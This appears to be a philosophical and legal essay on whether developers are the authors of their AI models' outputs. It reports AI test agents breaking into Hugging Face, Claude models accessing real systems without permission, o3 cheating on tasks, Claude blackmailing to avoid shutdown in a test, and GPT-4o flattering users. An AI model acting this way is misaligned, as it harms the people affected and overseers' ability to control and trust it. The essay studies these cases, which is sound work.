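California calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". Taken literally, this means that the break-in was OpenAI's own act, and an intentional one, because "attack", like "lie", seems to describe only intentional acts. OpenAI intended its agents to hack the software in the test, but it did not intend them to hack Hugging Face and did not know at the time that they were doing so. It therefore did not break into Hugging Face intentionally, even if it was careless.

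The state also wrote that the agents "launched a cyberattack", in the sentence before the one about "OpenAI's attack". Alabama, which opened its own investigation in August, also distinguishes OpenAI's role from the model's. In Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), OpenAI "unleashed" a model and the model gained unauthorized access. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed". That is true, but it does not settle the matter in OpenAI's favor, since nobody directed Johnson's landmine at the child it killed.

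The state probably doesn't need the phrase "OpenAI's attack", because most of its allegations concern things that people at OpenAI did, which, unlike the attack, are plainly OpenAI's own acts. It alleges that they decided to test a dangerous model, left out safeguards, restarted the tests after a breach and told the public that everything was under control.

We can test whether the legal claims need anything more by replacing the agents with something whose status is clear. Suppose a lock company hires former burglars to test its products and houses them in a building with a back door it knows is faulty. It falsely assures the neighbors that guards are on duty all night. Some of the burglars slip out and rob a bank. The robbery is their act, but the company has still endangered the neighborhood and misled its residents. Now suppose the company instead keeps a tank of acid in the building,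 with a faulty valve and the same false assurance about guards, and the acid leaks into the street. Acid is not an agent, but the neighbors can make the same two complaints. The legal claims therefore don't depend on whether AI agents are more like the burglars or more like the acid.

California's courts have already applied nuisance law in this way. In *People v ConAgra*, decided on appeal in 2017, three companies were liable for a public nuisance because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, knowing that it was hazardous. The court had to find that the companies had knowingly helped to create the hazard. It did not have to treat the painting of the houses, which others had done, as the companies' act. OpenAI may reply that a break-in at one company does not interfere with rights that the whole community shares. This is a serious objection to the nuisance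 claim, but it concerns who was in danger and has no bearing on who carried out the attack.

The claim about misleading statements depends even less on whether the attack was OpenAI's own act. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and did not provide it, the promise was misleading before any agent left the test environment. The attack helps to show that oversight was missing, but a surprise inspection might have shown the same thing.

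Whether the break-in was OpenAI's own act could matter in one part of the case. The Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state rely on violations of other laws. California's computer crime statute punishes people who knowingly access a computer and misuse its data without permission. If the state relied on that statute, it would have to explain how OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems. In some of their reasoning, the agents acknowledged that they had no permission, but this would help the state only if the law treated their knowledge as the company's. The state could avoid that dispute by relying on laws about how OpenAI ran its tests or described them to the public.

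California could therefore win by showing that OpenAI created a public danger, misled people or both, without the court deciding whether OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. The court could then order OpenAI to isolate its tests and pay penalties. The state could also lose without the court deciding that question. A judge might find that the danger was not public enough to be a nuisance and that OpenAI's safety promises were too vague to mislead anyone, but the break-in could still have been OpenAI's unintentional act.

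## What unpredictability and failed correction show across the cases

A court can leave open whose act the Hugging Face break-in was, but anyone asking whether developers author what their models do has to decide. Critics who deny that developers do so rely on unpredictability and failed attempts at correction, and the cases differ considerably on both. The table lists GPT-4o's flattery twice because OpenAI removed the flattery added by the April 2025 update but not the model's older tendency to flatter.

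| Case | Kind of behavior known beforehand? | Instance predictable? | Cause found later? | Correction | Did it work? | Model kept in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 update | Yes | No | Probably: several training changes combined | New system prompt, then rollback | Yes, for the added flattery | No |
| GPT-4o, older flattery | Yes | No | Partly: people often prefer agreement | Changes to training and prompts, new tests | Not fully | Yes |
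| Goblins | Only as some verbal habit or other | No | Yes, mostly | Personality retired, reward removed, instruction added | Partly; GPT-5.5 still had the habit | Yes |
| Cheating on tasks | Yes | Rarely | Partly: training that rewarded passing tests | Testers' instructions, later OpenAI's penalties in training | Instructions often failed; penalties seem to have helped more | Yes |
| Insecure-code GPT-4o | Not specifically | No | Partly: a villainous pattern from pretraining | Retraining on good data | Mostly, with some hidden misbehavior left | Never a product |
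| Bing's "Sydney" | Apparently, from an earlier trial | No | No, only conjectures | Shorter conversations | Avoided the trigger but left the model unchanged | Yes |
| Grok, July 2025 | Yes | No | Yes, mostly: old instructions | Instructions removed | Ended the outburst; the model stayed hard to steer | Yes, after a pause |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes, from earlier escapes | No | Partly: impossible tasks and missing safeguards | Known escape routes closed before the attack | No | Yes, tests resumed |

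Of these cases, o3's cheating came closest to being predictable. The model cheated in every run of one METR task, so after a dozen runs anyone could have predicted with some confidence that it would cheat in the next. But nobody would say that this predictability changed whose act the cheating was.

Finding the cause of a behavior did not guarantee a fix. OpenAI traced the goblin habit to a reward signal, but its next model still had it. By contrast, OpenAI reversed the April update within days, before it had finished working out what went wrong. Not knowing why a model does something is therefore a separate excuse from being unable to stop it, and a developer may be entitled to one without the other.

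The argument from failed correction uses the second excuse. Its conclusion could rest on the claim that the developer disowned the behavior, that the developer couldn't control it, or that it belongs to the model.

### Does trying to stop a behavior disown it?

To disown something can mean to reject it or to deny having done it. If a newsreader accidentally turns a minister's name into an obscenity on live radio, she apologizes at once, and nobody thinks the word expressed her opinion of the minister. She rejects the word, but she apologizes because she said it. She was intentionally reading the news aloud, and on this occasion that included saying an obscenity.

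OpenAI rejected GPT-4o's flattery in much the same way. It said that the effects were unintended and that launching the update was a mistake, but also that interpreting users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". This admission concerns the launch and doesn't settle who authored each reply. Still, OpenAI rejected the behavior without attributing it to anyone else.

A critic could answer that some of our actions are foreign to us in a deeper way than a slip of the tongue. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known example in 1971. An addict hates his addiction and struggles against it, but always takes the drug in the end. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When the craving moves him to take the drug, Frankfurt says, he can truthfully describe it as "a force other than his own". Frankfurt (1976), in *Identification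 and externality*, argued that a desire can occur in someone's mind and still be external to him, like a bodily movement that he undergoes but does not make.

Frankfurt was describing a conflict within one mind, so his account of the addict doesn't apply to a developer and its model. OpenAI's written rule against sycophancy resembles the addict's wish to refrain, and the flattery resembles the craving. But a model's disposition to flatter is not one of its developer's desires, so the developer can't have disowned it as one. The closest thing to a craving at the company would be its wish for good ratings, which few companies regard as a foreign force.

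The unwilling addict who finds a dealer, haggles over the price and prepares a syringe does all of this intentionally, however much he wishes he didn't, and by Davidson's test that makes him an agent. Frankfurt concluded that the addict doesn't take the drug of his own free will and is not morally responsible for taking it. Some later philosophers go further and treat a person in this state as passive, so that his behavior is not fully his own action. That is hard to believe of someone who takes so many deliberate steps to get the drug and use it.

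Disowning also comes in degrees. The philosopher Greenspan observes that Frankfurt's examples typically involve impulses that people reject as shameful or degrading, but as a former smoker, she recalls little conflict about being a smoker as such. A company whose chatbot's flattery pleases its customers may likewise feel little conflict about it, whatever its published rules say. What a company gives up to stop a behavior is better evidence than those rules of how far it disowns that behavior. OpenAI withdrew a popular update to stop the flattery but was more relaxed about the goblins.

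### Does a failed correction show a lack of control?

If a driver's brakes fail after a repair and she hits the car in front, the collision is still her act, though we excuse her. Another driver knows that her brakes are faulty but sets out anyway. She presses the pedal as hard as she can and still hits the car in front. She has no more control at that moment than the first driver had. Trying to stop doesn't make the collision anyone else's act, and because she knew about the brakes, it doesn't excuse her either.

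A tic is a better example for the critic. A man with Tourette syndrome jerks his head, even though he has tried for years not to. Many people with tics can hold them back for a while, though with growing discomfort, so a tic is not quite a reflex. But on the usual view, the man isn't doing anything intentional that could also be described as jerking his head.

OpenAI calls the goblin habit a "tic", which fits in that nobody chose the word "goblin". But a tic interrupts what a person is doing, while each mention of a goblin was part of an answer that OpenAI's service existed to give. In that respect, the mentions were more like the newsreader's slip.

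Frankfurt thought an excuse required more than lack of control. He also imagined a willing addict, who can't stop either but is glad of his craving. *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (Sripada 2017) explains that the two differ in whether their drug-taking expresses who they are. Frankfurt excuses only the unwilling one. If he is right, a developer that can't stop its model from flattering people, and doesn't much mind, is not excused by its inability.

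A developer's lack of control is also more limited than an addict's. A developer may be unable to control what its model says, but it usually controls whether the model runs, while a man with a tic can't turn the tic off. OpenAI needed about a day to replace the April version of GPT-4o, and Microsoft could shorten everyone's conversations with Bing at once. The main exception is a developer that has published its model's weights. Other people can then run copies that it can't recall, though it had control until it published them.

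Finally, a correction may fail because it was weak, not because the behavior is hard to correct. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. But the testers had changed only the wording of a request, so o3's developer might still have been able to reduce the cheating by training the model differently.

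### How well correction works

Anthropic published the most detailed recent comparison of remedies, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, the company had found that models from several companies, including its own Claude, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. To try to train this behavior out, the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples in their main experiments. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three invented situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

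The researchers tried the obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a very similar temptation and resisted it, but misbehavior fell surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions, such as to be honest and respect established rules, and deleted these instructions before training. In the new examples, the AI made the right choice and was more likely to discuss its ethics. Training on the best set of these examples cut misbehavior to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data cut it to about 1%.

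A more unusual set of examples worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, so the AI had no temptation of its own to resist. The quality of the answers mattered, however. Claude revised each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without this step misbehavior was 19%. In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

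Kutasov and colleagues also found that a correction can seem more effective than it is. Training on imitations of the test reduced misbehavior on the test but did not help on a separate, broader audit. Anthropic had used this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The researchers do not claim that their better methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

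Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Claude and other systems had meanwhile attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey was also concerned that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to check a correction by reading what a model writes. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues tried a good deal of training that didn't carry over to new situations before finding some that did.

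The prospects are better for faults that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten such faults, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The agents searched the literature, then proposed and tested training methods. Each training run took about half an hour on a single chip. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten faults, including on tests held back from the agents, and beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) adds that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner say only that the fixes largely preserved them.

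Most of these corrections partly succeeded, which weakens the argument from failed correction. A developer that cuts a behavior from 22% of cases to 3% has shown that it can influence the behavior, so it can hardly claim to have had no control over it. It also knows about the remaining 3%, because it measured them. Suppose a chatbot gives flattering feedback to 5% of a million people a day, and a correction cuts this to 0.5%. Each day, 45,000 fewer people get flattery, and 5,000 still do. The company deserves credit for the reduction, but it knew roughly how many people would still get flattery, and reducing the number does not make the remaining replies any less its act.

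A partly successful correction is a better excuse when the developer has good reason to believe it fully worked. METR publicly warned in June 2025 that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The developer would then see no more cheating and might honestly believe it had stopped. But Kutasov and colleagues have since shown how misleading a test can be when a model has trained on something close to it. Given both the warning and this finding, a developer that checks its correction only on examples similar to the training data now has much less of an excuse.

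### Does persistence make the behavior the model's own?

People may start to think of a behavior as part of a model's character if repeated attempts to remove it fail. Scanlon, in *Reasons and Passions*, credits Frankfurt with renewing interest in when an action or mental state "belongs" to a person. The critic would say that flattery belongs to a model when its developer can't remove it.

When a person's craving or tic persists despite years of effort, people often take that as a sign that it is foreign to the person. The critic may reply that someone with a craving is resisting himself, whereas a developer is resisting something else, as a parent does. If a boy keeps telling jokes at dinner despite his parents' efforts to stop him, the jokes are certainly his own. But they were his own the first time he told one, because he was already someone who acts. Persistence alone doesn't show that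 something is acting, since damp can come back through three coats of paint and nobody thinks the wall is doing it.

An unintended behavior can also persist because training barely covered the situations in which it appears. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Claude's training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, and concluded that a gap in the training was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, while the blackmail test let it act on its own. They think that in this unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

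The tic and the addiction also show why the three readings, even combined, can't establish the critic's conclusion. The man with the tic and the unwilling addict both reject what happens, can't prevent it and have failed for years to get rid of it. Yet the addict acts when he takes the drug, while on the usual view the man with the tic does not act when his head jerks. A developer that intentionally runs a chatbot for the public acts too, like the addict.

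### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

We blame a drunk driver for missing a bend in the road even if he was too drunk to judge it. Philosophers often explain this by tracing, which means basing someone's responsibility for a later event on an earlier free choice. As *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song* (2016) explains, many theories hold that people are responsible only if they can recognize moral reasons and act on them. On these theories, a driver who lost that ability by drinking would escape blame for the crash unless his responsibility for getting drunk carried over to it. Tracing applies similarly to the driver with the faulty brakes, who could not stop at the junction but could have chosen not to drive.

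Tracing works less well when the person had no way to foresee where the earlier choice would lead. Vargas (2005) argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* that this is true of many cases that seem to call for tracing. In his best-known example, Jeff makes himself obnoxious as a teenager because obnoxious boys seem to be popular with girls. Years later, as a manager, he lays off some employees tactlessly. Jeff seems blameworthy for his rudeness, though at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. In Vargas's view, we must give up tracing, rethink how much knowledge responsibility requires, or accept that we are responsible less often than we suppose.

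In *Truth About Tracing*, John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini defend tracing by replying that blame requires only that the general kind of outcome was foreseeable. Jeff couldn't have foreseen those layoffs, but he could have foreseen that becoming obnoxious would lead him to treat people badly. But Jeff is an easy case for this reply because he set out to become obnoxious. A company that unknowingly fine-tuned its model on insecure code in January 2025 would not have made a comparable choice. OpenAI made such a choice when it restarted its hacking tests in July 2026, knowing that agents had already escaped.

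Canadian courts have sometimes let the guilty mind involved in getting drunk substitute for the guilty mind that a later crime requires. In *Transferred culpability and the problem of voluntary intoxication* (2025), Evan Tiffany rejects the idea that culpability transfers from one time to another. He argues that a person can instead be culpable for a later harm because an earlier act caused it. A developer's fault would then lie in a careless launch, and the model's bad replies would be harms that the launch caused.

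On either account, tracing is used to assign blame, not to determine who did something. The accordion effect extends authorship from an earlier act to a later event, and its conditions are different. In *People v Decina* (1956), New York's highest court ruled that prosecutors could charge a man who had gone driving although he knew he was prone to seizures. He had one at the wheel, and his car killed four children. His bodily movements during the seizure were not actions, but he had set out intentionally, and on Davidson's account he killed the children by driving. Unforeseeability can block the tracing of blame without changing who did the killing. If it had been the first seizure of his life, he would still have killed the children, but there would have been no earlier fault to trace. Another agent's intervention can block the extension of authorship even when blame can be traced. If a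 vicious dog bites someone, we may trace the blame to its owner, but she has not bitten anyone.

### Keeping a flawed model in use

Under the legal doctrine of ratification, people can adopt acts that they did not authorize. If an assistant buys a boat in her employer's name without permission, and the employer finds out and sails it all summer, the contract binds him as if he had approved it from the start. Ratification generally requires the employer to know the important facts, but his conduct can show consent even if he says nothing.

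Perhaps a developer ratifies a model's behavior by continuing to offer the model after a correction has failed. Anthropic could be an example. In July 2026, it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another in August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, so it knew of them and continued to use models that had them.

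The main objection is that people keep flawed things for their good qualities. The employer could have returned the boat, but a developer can't reject the flattery and keep the rest of the model. A city that leaves its roads open knows that some people will die on them. It may be right to keep them open anyway, but that doesn't mean it approves of any of the deaths. Anthropic had also publicly described the two tendencies as faults, which counts against the idea that it adopted them. And some faults appear only in use. After the flattery episode, OpenAI said, correctly, that no set of tests will catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtler problems, but this also means that customers do some of the testing.

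The objection weakens as correction gets easier. If half an hour of training would remove much of a chatbot's sycophancy without making it less capable, a company that skips the training can't say it had to accept flattery to make a useful product. If it kept the flattery because flattered customers stay longer, it would be using flattery as a means, like Bratman's terror bomber, and would be the intentional author of the flattery that followed.

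Defenders of the artifact view cannot easily appeal to ratification. The employer could ratify the purchase of the boat only because his assistant, a separate agent, had made it. If a model is not an agent, its outputs were never someone else's acts for the company to adopt. The defender can say instead that keeping a model in use is a new act by the company, which affects only what comes after it.

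## If the output is not the developer's act, whose act is it?

If a model's outputs were the company's own acts from the start, the company would not need to ratify them. Defenders of the artifact view can argue by elimination that the outputs were the company's acts.

1. Every output is somebody's act.
2. The model is not an agent, so the output is not the model's act.
3. The user did not choose what the output says, so it is not the user's act.
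4. The developer is the only candidate left.
5. So the output is the developer's act.

Unlike the argument from Davidson's test, this one doesn't depend on anything the developer did. A detective who clears the cook and the gardener can conclude that the nephew pushed the old man downstairs only if the detective is sure that somebody pushed him, that nobody else was in the house, and that the cook and the gardener are innocent.

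### Is the model an agent?

Whether we can rule out that the output is the model's act depends on how much it takes to be an agent. On a minimal account by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, an agent is any system that is part of an environment and produces an effect on it. A model that deletes a customer's files is then an agent, but so is an earthquake, as Floridi and Sanders accept. The philosopher van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that "agent" then means little more than "cause". She calls something an agent only if things can be "up to" it.

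The minimal account doesn't help a critic of developer authorship. Johnson's landmine also produces an effect on its environment, yet the people who designed and laid it still have a part in the explosion. To be a rival author, the model would have to be an agent in something like van Lier's sense.

Van Lier leaves open whether current systems meet her standard. She discusses laboratories in which an AI system designs experiments and a robot carries them out. Such a laboratory runs without supervision, which looks like autonomy, but it is limited to experiments that its equipment and training allow, so "high-level automation" might also describe it. A coding model that finds its own way to cheat is a similar case.

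*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a middle position. It credits the models with rich internal representations but not with unified beliefs or intentions, and recommends using words like "intention" only for carefully specified functional roles. On this view, we could say that a coding model has the goal of passing tests, meaning that it changes its methods when the tests change. That description would be useful, but it wouldn't settle whether the cheating is the model's act.

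### Sampling and choosing

The engineer Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be morally responsible for anything. In his view, only an agent that can commit itself to a course of action can be responsible. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself and the ability to regard its actions as its own. Keshet thinks models lack both. He compares their outputs to a thermometer's reading, which is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way.

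His title refers to the way a model produces text. Suppose that in the reply to the man with the umbrella shop, the word after "your plan is" has a 0.6 probability of being "brilliant" and a 0.4 probability of being "risky". If the man asked ten times, he would get about four warnings. Keshet argues that a random draw is not a decision, even if the model may seem to make up its mind each time, because nothing has weighed one answer against the other.

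Keshet is right that randomness doesn't amount to choice, but it doesn't rule out choice either. If neuroscientists found that chance events in the brain affect our decisions, we wouldn't conclude that nobody decides anything. Developers can also switch off the randomness by having the model always pick the most probable token, and that wouldn't change whether there is an agent. His case therefore depends on his claims about meaning and commitment.

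Part of Keshet's support for those claims is out of date. He writes that models learn by predicting human text and that sampling plays no part in their training. That is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it has sampled. He also says that models do not respond to reasons, but warnings against cheating changed several models' behavior, in some cases a great deal. He could answer that a model can react to a sentence that states a reason without recognizing it as a reason. This may be correct, but it is hard to test.

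Moral responsibility also requires more than acting does. A toddler who throws a plate isn't morally responsible, but she did throw it. Even if Keshet has shown that models can't be responsible, a critic can still say that models act, as toddlers and dogs do. To rule this out, Keshet needs his claim that nothing means anything to a model, since some things presumably mean something to a dog. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* observes that until recently, anything that could explain itself in words could also answer for what it did. We have little practice in judging something that can explain itself but can't answer for what it does.

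Even if Keshet's argument is sound and the output is not the model's act, it does not follow that it is the developer's. Keshet concludes that responsibility remains with "human designers, deployers, users, and institutions", but this does not settle which of them did what.

His tests don't single out the developer either. A company can justify or repudiate its conduct, so it is the right kind of thing to hold responsible. But so is a person who has an epileptic seizure, and Keshet uses seizures as an example of harm for which we don't usually hold the person responsible. So being the only candidate of the right kind doesn't make the company responsible for an output. Nobody at OpenAI had read the flattering replies, let alone endorsed them. The company had committed itself only to running a service that replies to people. To show that a particular reply was also the company's act, the defender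 needs the accordion effect, which makes the elimination argument unnecessary.

### The user's part

Users who jailbreak a model sometimes choose its output quite precisely, but ordinary users also partly choose it. Van Lier argues that ChatGPT and its user produce a text together, because the user writes the prompt, checks the result and asks for corrections. She borrows the philosopher Sven Nyholm's idea of collaborative agency, in which a person supervises and a machine is the subordinate partner. This is a good description of somebody who spends an afternoon drafting a report with a chatbot, but a poor one of the person who asked Bing when *Avatar* was showing.

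*The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) gives an example that falls between the two. A user asks a model to "demonstrate" that some intervention works, requests references, and then presents the text as an objective summary of the evidence. Suppose the model made up two of the references. The user chose the conclusion but not the false references, so even one page of text can mix content the user chose with content the user didn't. Passing the page off as objective was still the user's own act, regardless of who else had a part in writing it.

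The paper concludes that no single actor bears responsibility for such outputs. Authorship might be shared as well. The elimination argument assumes that an output has exactly one author, but when two people carry a piano upstairs, neither carries it alone, and it doesn't follow that a third person did. Johnson's account also implies shared authorship, because it holds that designer, artifact and user act together.

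### Outputs that are nobody's act

The first premise, that every output is somebody's act, is the easiest to overlook. When a storm brings down a branch on a parked car, nobody has crushed the car. The tree's owner may still be to blame if she knew the tree was rotten and did nothing. Her neglect is her own conduct, and we can criticize it without claiming that she crushed the car. A legislature could also make her pay for the damage even if she had inspected the tree every month.

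Strict liability for products works this way. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Union's version, which covers AI products released from December 9, 2026. It also cites a 1944 opinion by Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California, in a case where an exploding Coca-Cola bottle cut a waitress's hand. Traynor argued that the manufacturer should pay because it can insure against such injuries and spread the cost among the public, a reason that applies even if the injury was nobody's act.

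A defender of the elimination argument may reply that outputs differ from branches and bottles because they consist of words, and words need a speaker. An American court was reluctant to assume this in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where the company behind a chatbot argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's outputs. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) report in *Operational Agency* that the judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the outputs were speech, and questioned whether they were expressive if no human had made an expressive choice. The judge nonetheless let a product liability claim about the chatbot's design go ahead, without ruling that anybody had said the words.

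The comparison with the branch is limited, because a company runs a chatbot so that it will reply to people, whereas trees don't exist to drop branches. The outputs most like the branch would come from an interruption. If a failing memory chip corrupted a model's weights and the model then answered a customer with a slur, that would resemble Davidson's jogged elbow, because something from outside would have disrupted what the company was doing. Sycophancy and the goblin habit are learned dispositions, not interruptions. So some outputs may well be nobody's act, but GPT-4o's flattery is not a promising example.

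An output can have an author even if nobody can find that person, just as an anonymous letter does. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements of people, institutions and AI systems make accountability impossible unless the arrangement itself changes. They derived 20 warning signs from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of them in a real case. An agent running on OpenClaw, a free program, had published an attack on a programmer who rejected its code, and nobody could identify the person operating it. This is a serious problem for anyone seeking an explanation or compensation, but it doesn't mean the attack had no author.

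### How people assign causation and blame

Ordinary people seem willing to name an AI system as a cause of harm, and even to blame it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants. In the first, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides to hack hundreds of bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI as a cause of the losses at 80 on average and the user at 42. Their average blame ratings were 78 for the AI and 45 for the user.

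The other four experiments had about 160 participants each. When the user explicitly told the AI to hack the bank, the order reversed, and participants rated the user 82 as a cause and the AI 62. The gap in blame was wider, with 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and a person decided to hack the bank. Participants rated that person just over 92 as a cause, compared with about 80 for the AI that had made the same decision.

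The fourth experiment added the developer. In one version, the user again asked only for money, and the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. Participants rated the developer about as high as the AI as a cause, even though the developer was further removed from the hacking. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. Under the elimination argument, only one of the developer and the model can be the author. These participants evidently did not choose between the two, and they did not have to, because they rated each on a separate scale.

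In the other version, the developer knew from its tests that the AI could attack banks, and a malicious user told it to do so. Participants blamed the user most but thought the developer was best placed to foresee the harm. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants were thinking of the general danger of such attacks (foreseeability in kind) rather than this particular attack (foreseeability in instance).

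The wording of the stories may explain some of the results. Participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and made its decision "autonomously", so the story already described it as an agent. In the fifth experiment, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's average rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, although he had made the same request. Ratings that depend this much on how the AI is described are poor evidence of what the user did.

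Nguyen, Xu and colleagues came closer to testing the elimination argument. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deletes a business's data. The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

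In 71 of 97 judgments, people assigned at least part of the AI's share to the user or the victim. If they had followed the elimination argument, they would have assigned all of it to the company. Three jurors gave identical first answers about a leaked manuscript but then responded differently.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer from all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
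| One juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | Excluded |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | Excluded |
| The third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | Excluded |

Only the juror who raised the company's share to 55% treated the AI's fault as the company's. The juror who chose 47% scaled up everyone's share proportionally, perhaps only to make the numbers add up to 100. But in 26 of 95 judgments, the user or victim received a larger share than proportional scaling would have given them. The juror who finished at 30% blamed the company less once the AI was excluded. Another participant, in a different case, stated the artifact view's reasoning: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

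People can blame an AI system without believing that it has a mind. The jurors' tendency to blame the AI was at most weakly related to how much planning, self-control or feeling they attributed to the AI systems they used themselves. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbots, 13 participants held the model responsible in a scenario about hidden reasoning, while 11 blamed the company and 2 the user. Some of the 13 may have meant only that the fault lay in how the model worked, as we might blame the brakes for a crash.

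Such judgments matter in court, where jurors often decide who was at fault. Carro and Lagnado add that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. The experiments can therefore help to predict verdicts, and lawyers can learn from them that excluding the AI may leave the victim with less compensation. But the experiments record people's opinions, which can't establish whether a model is an agent. Participants also rated causation, blame and fault, and a person can give a high score for any of these without having a view about whose act the hacking was.

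### Two proposals for the law

Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang published two proposals within weeks of each other in 2026 that treat unforeseeable outputs in opposite ways. The earlier one, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), describes modern AI as having "fluid agency", meaning that its behavior is partly random, develops through interaction with users and adapts to new contexts. They argue that human and machine contributions become so entangled that nobody can reliably separate them. They conclude that courts should stop looking for the origin of a harm and ask who was in the best position to manage the risk beforehand.

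In high-risk fields, this could mean strict liability for developers and wider liability for organizations that use AI, with reductions for those that tested and monitored their systems carefully. For common but less serious harms, Mukherjee and Chang suggest a fund that pays victims regardless of fault, like the American scheme for vaccine injuries. A victim could then receive compensation even if nobody could have foreseen the output.

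None of this requires the harmful output to have an author. Copyright does require one, and Mukherjee and Chang would presume that the author is the person who directed the work, who will often be the user. A user could then own a paragraph while the model's developer pays for the damage it does. That may be a sensible way to allocate rights and costs, but it would be a strange theory of who wrote the paragraph, and Mukherjee and Chang present their presumption only as a practical default.

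Their claim that origins are untraceable is too strong for some of these cases. OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward signal, and xAI traced much of Grok's outburst to three lines of instructions. But strict liability doesn't depend on this claim, because Traynor's argument about insurance would apply even if everyone knew why the bottle exploded.

*Operational Agency* takes the more traditional approach of looking for somebody at fault. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat what an AI system pursues as evidence of the intentions of the people behind it, what it can predict as evidence of what those people could have foreseen, and its safeguards as evidence of how careful they were. Nobody would be at fault if an output was unforeseeable and the safeguards were reasonable. But an output wouldn't count as unforeseeable if a reasonable inquiry would have revealed the risk, or if the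 risk had been flagged in the system's own records.

The imaginary company that unknowingly fine-tuned its assistant on insecure code in January 2025 could have to pay under strict liability if the model's advice led to an injury, however careful the company had been. Under *Operational Agency*, it might owe nothing, provided it had tested the model properly.

Two of these kinds of evidence are unreliable for unintended behavior. Mukherjee and Chang call a system's goals "the encoded, operational will of its human creators", but OpenAI's reward signal favored goblins even though nobody at the company wanted them. What a model can predict may also be poor evidence of what its developer could have foreseen, since even leading models can hardly predict which fine-tuning data will cause misbehavior.

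This second proposal requires someone to be at fault, but usually doesn't require anyone to be the author of the output, because the fault lies in how people set the system's goals or neglected its safeguards. The exception is the criminal law doctrine of the innocent agent, which Mukherjee and Chang would extend to AI. If a man gives a nurse a poisoned drink for a patient and she delivers it without knowing it was poisoned, the law treats him as the poisoner. The doctrine applies to someone who willfully brings about a crime through another, so it could cover a fraudster who uses a chatbot to defraud pensioners, but not OpenAI when its model flatters users.
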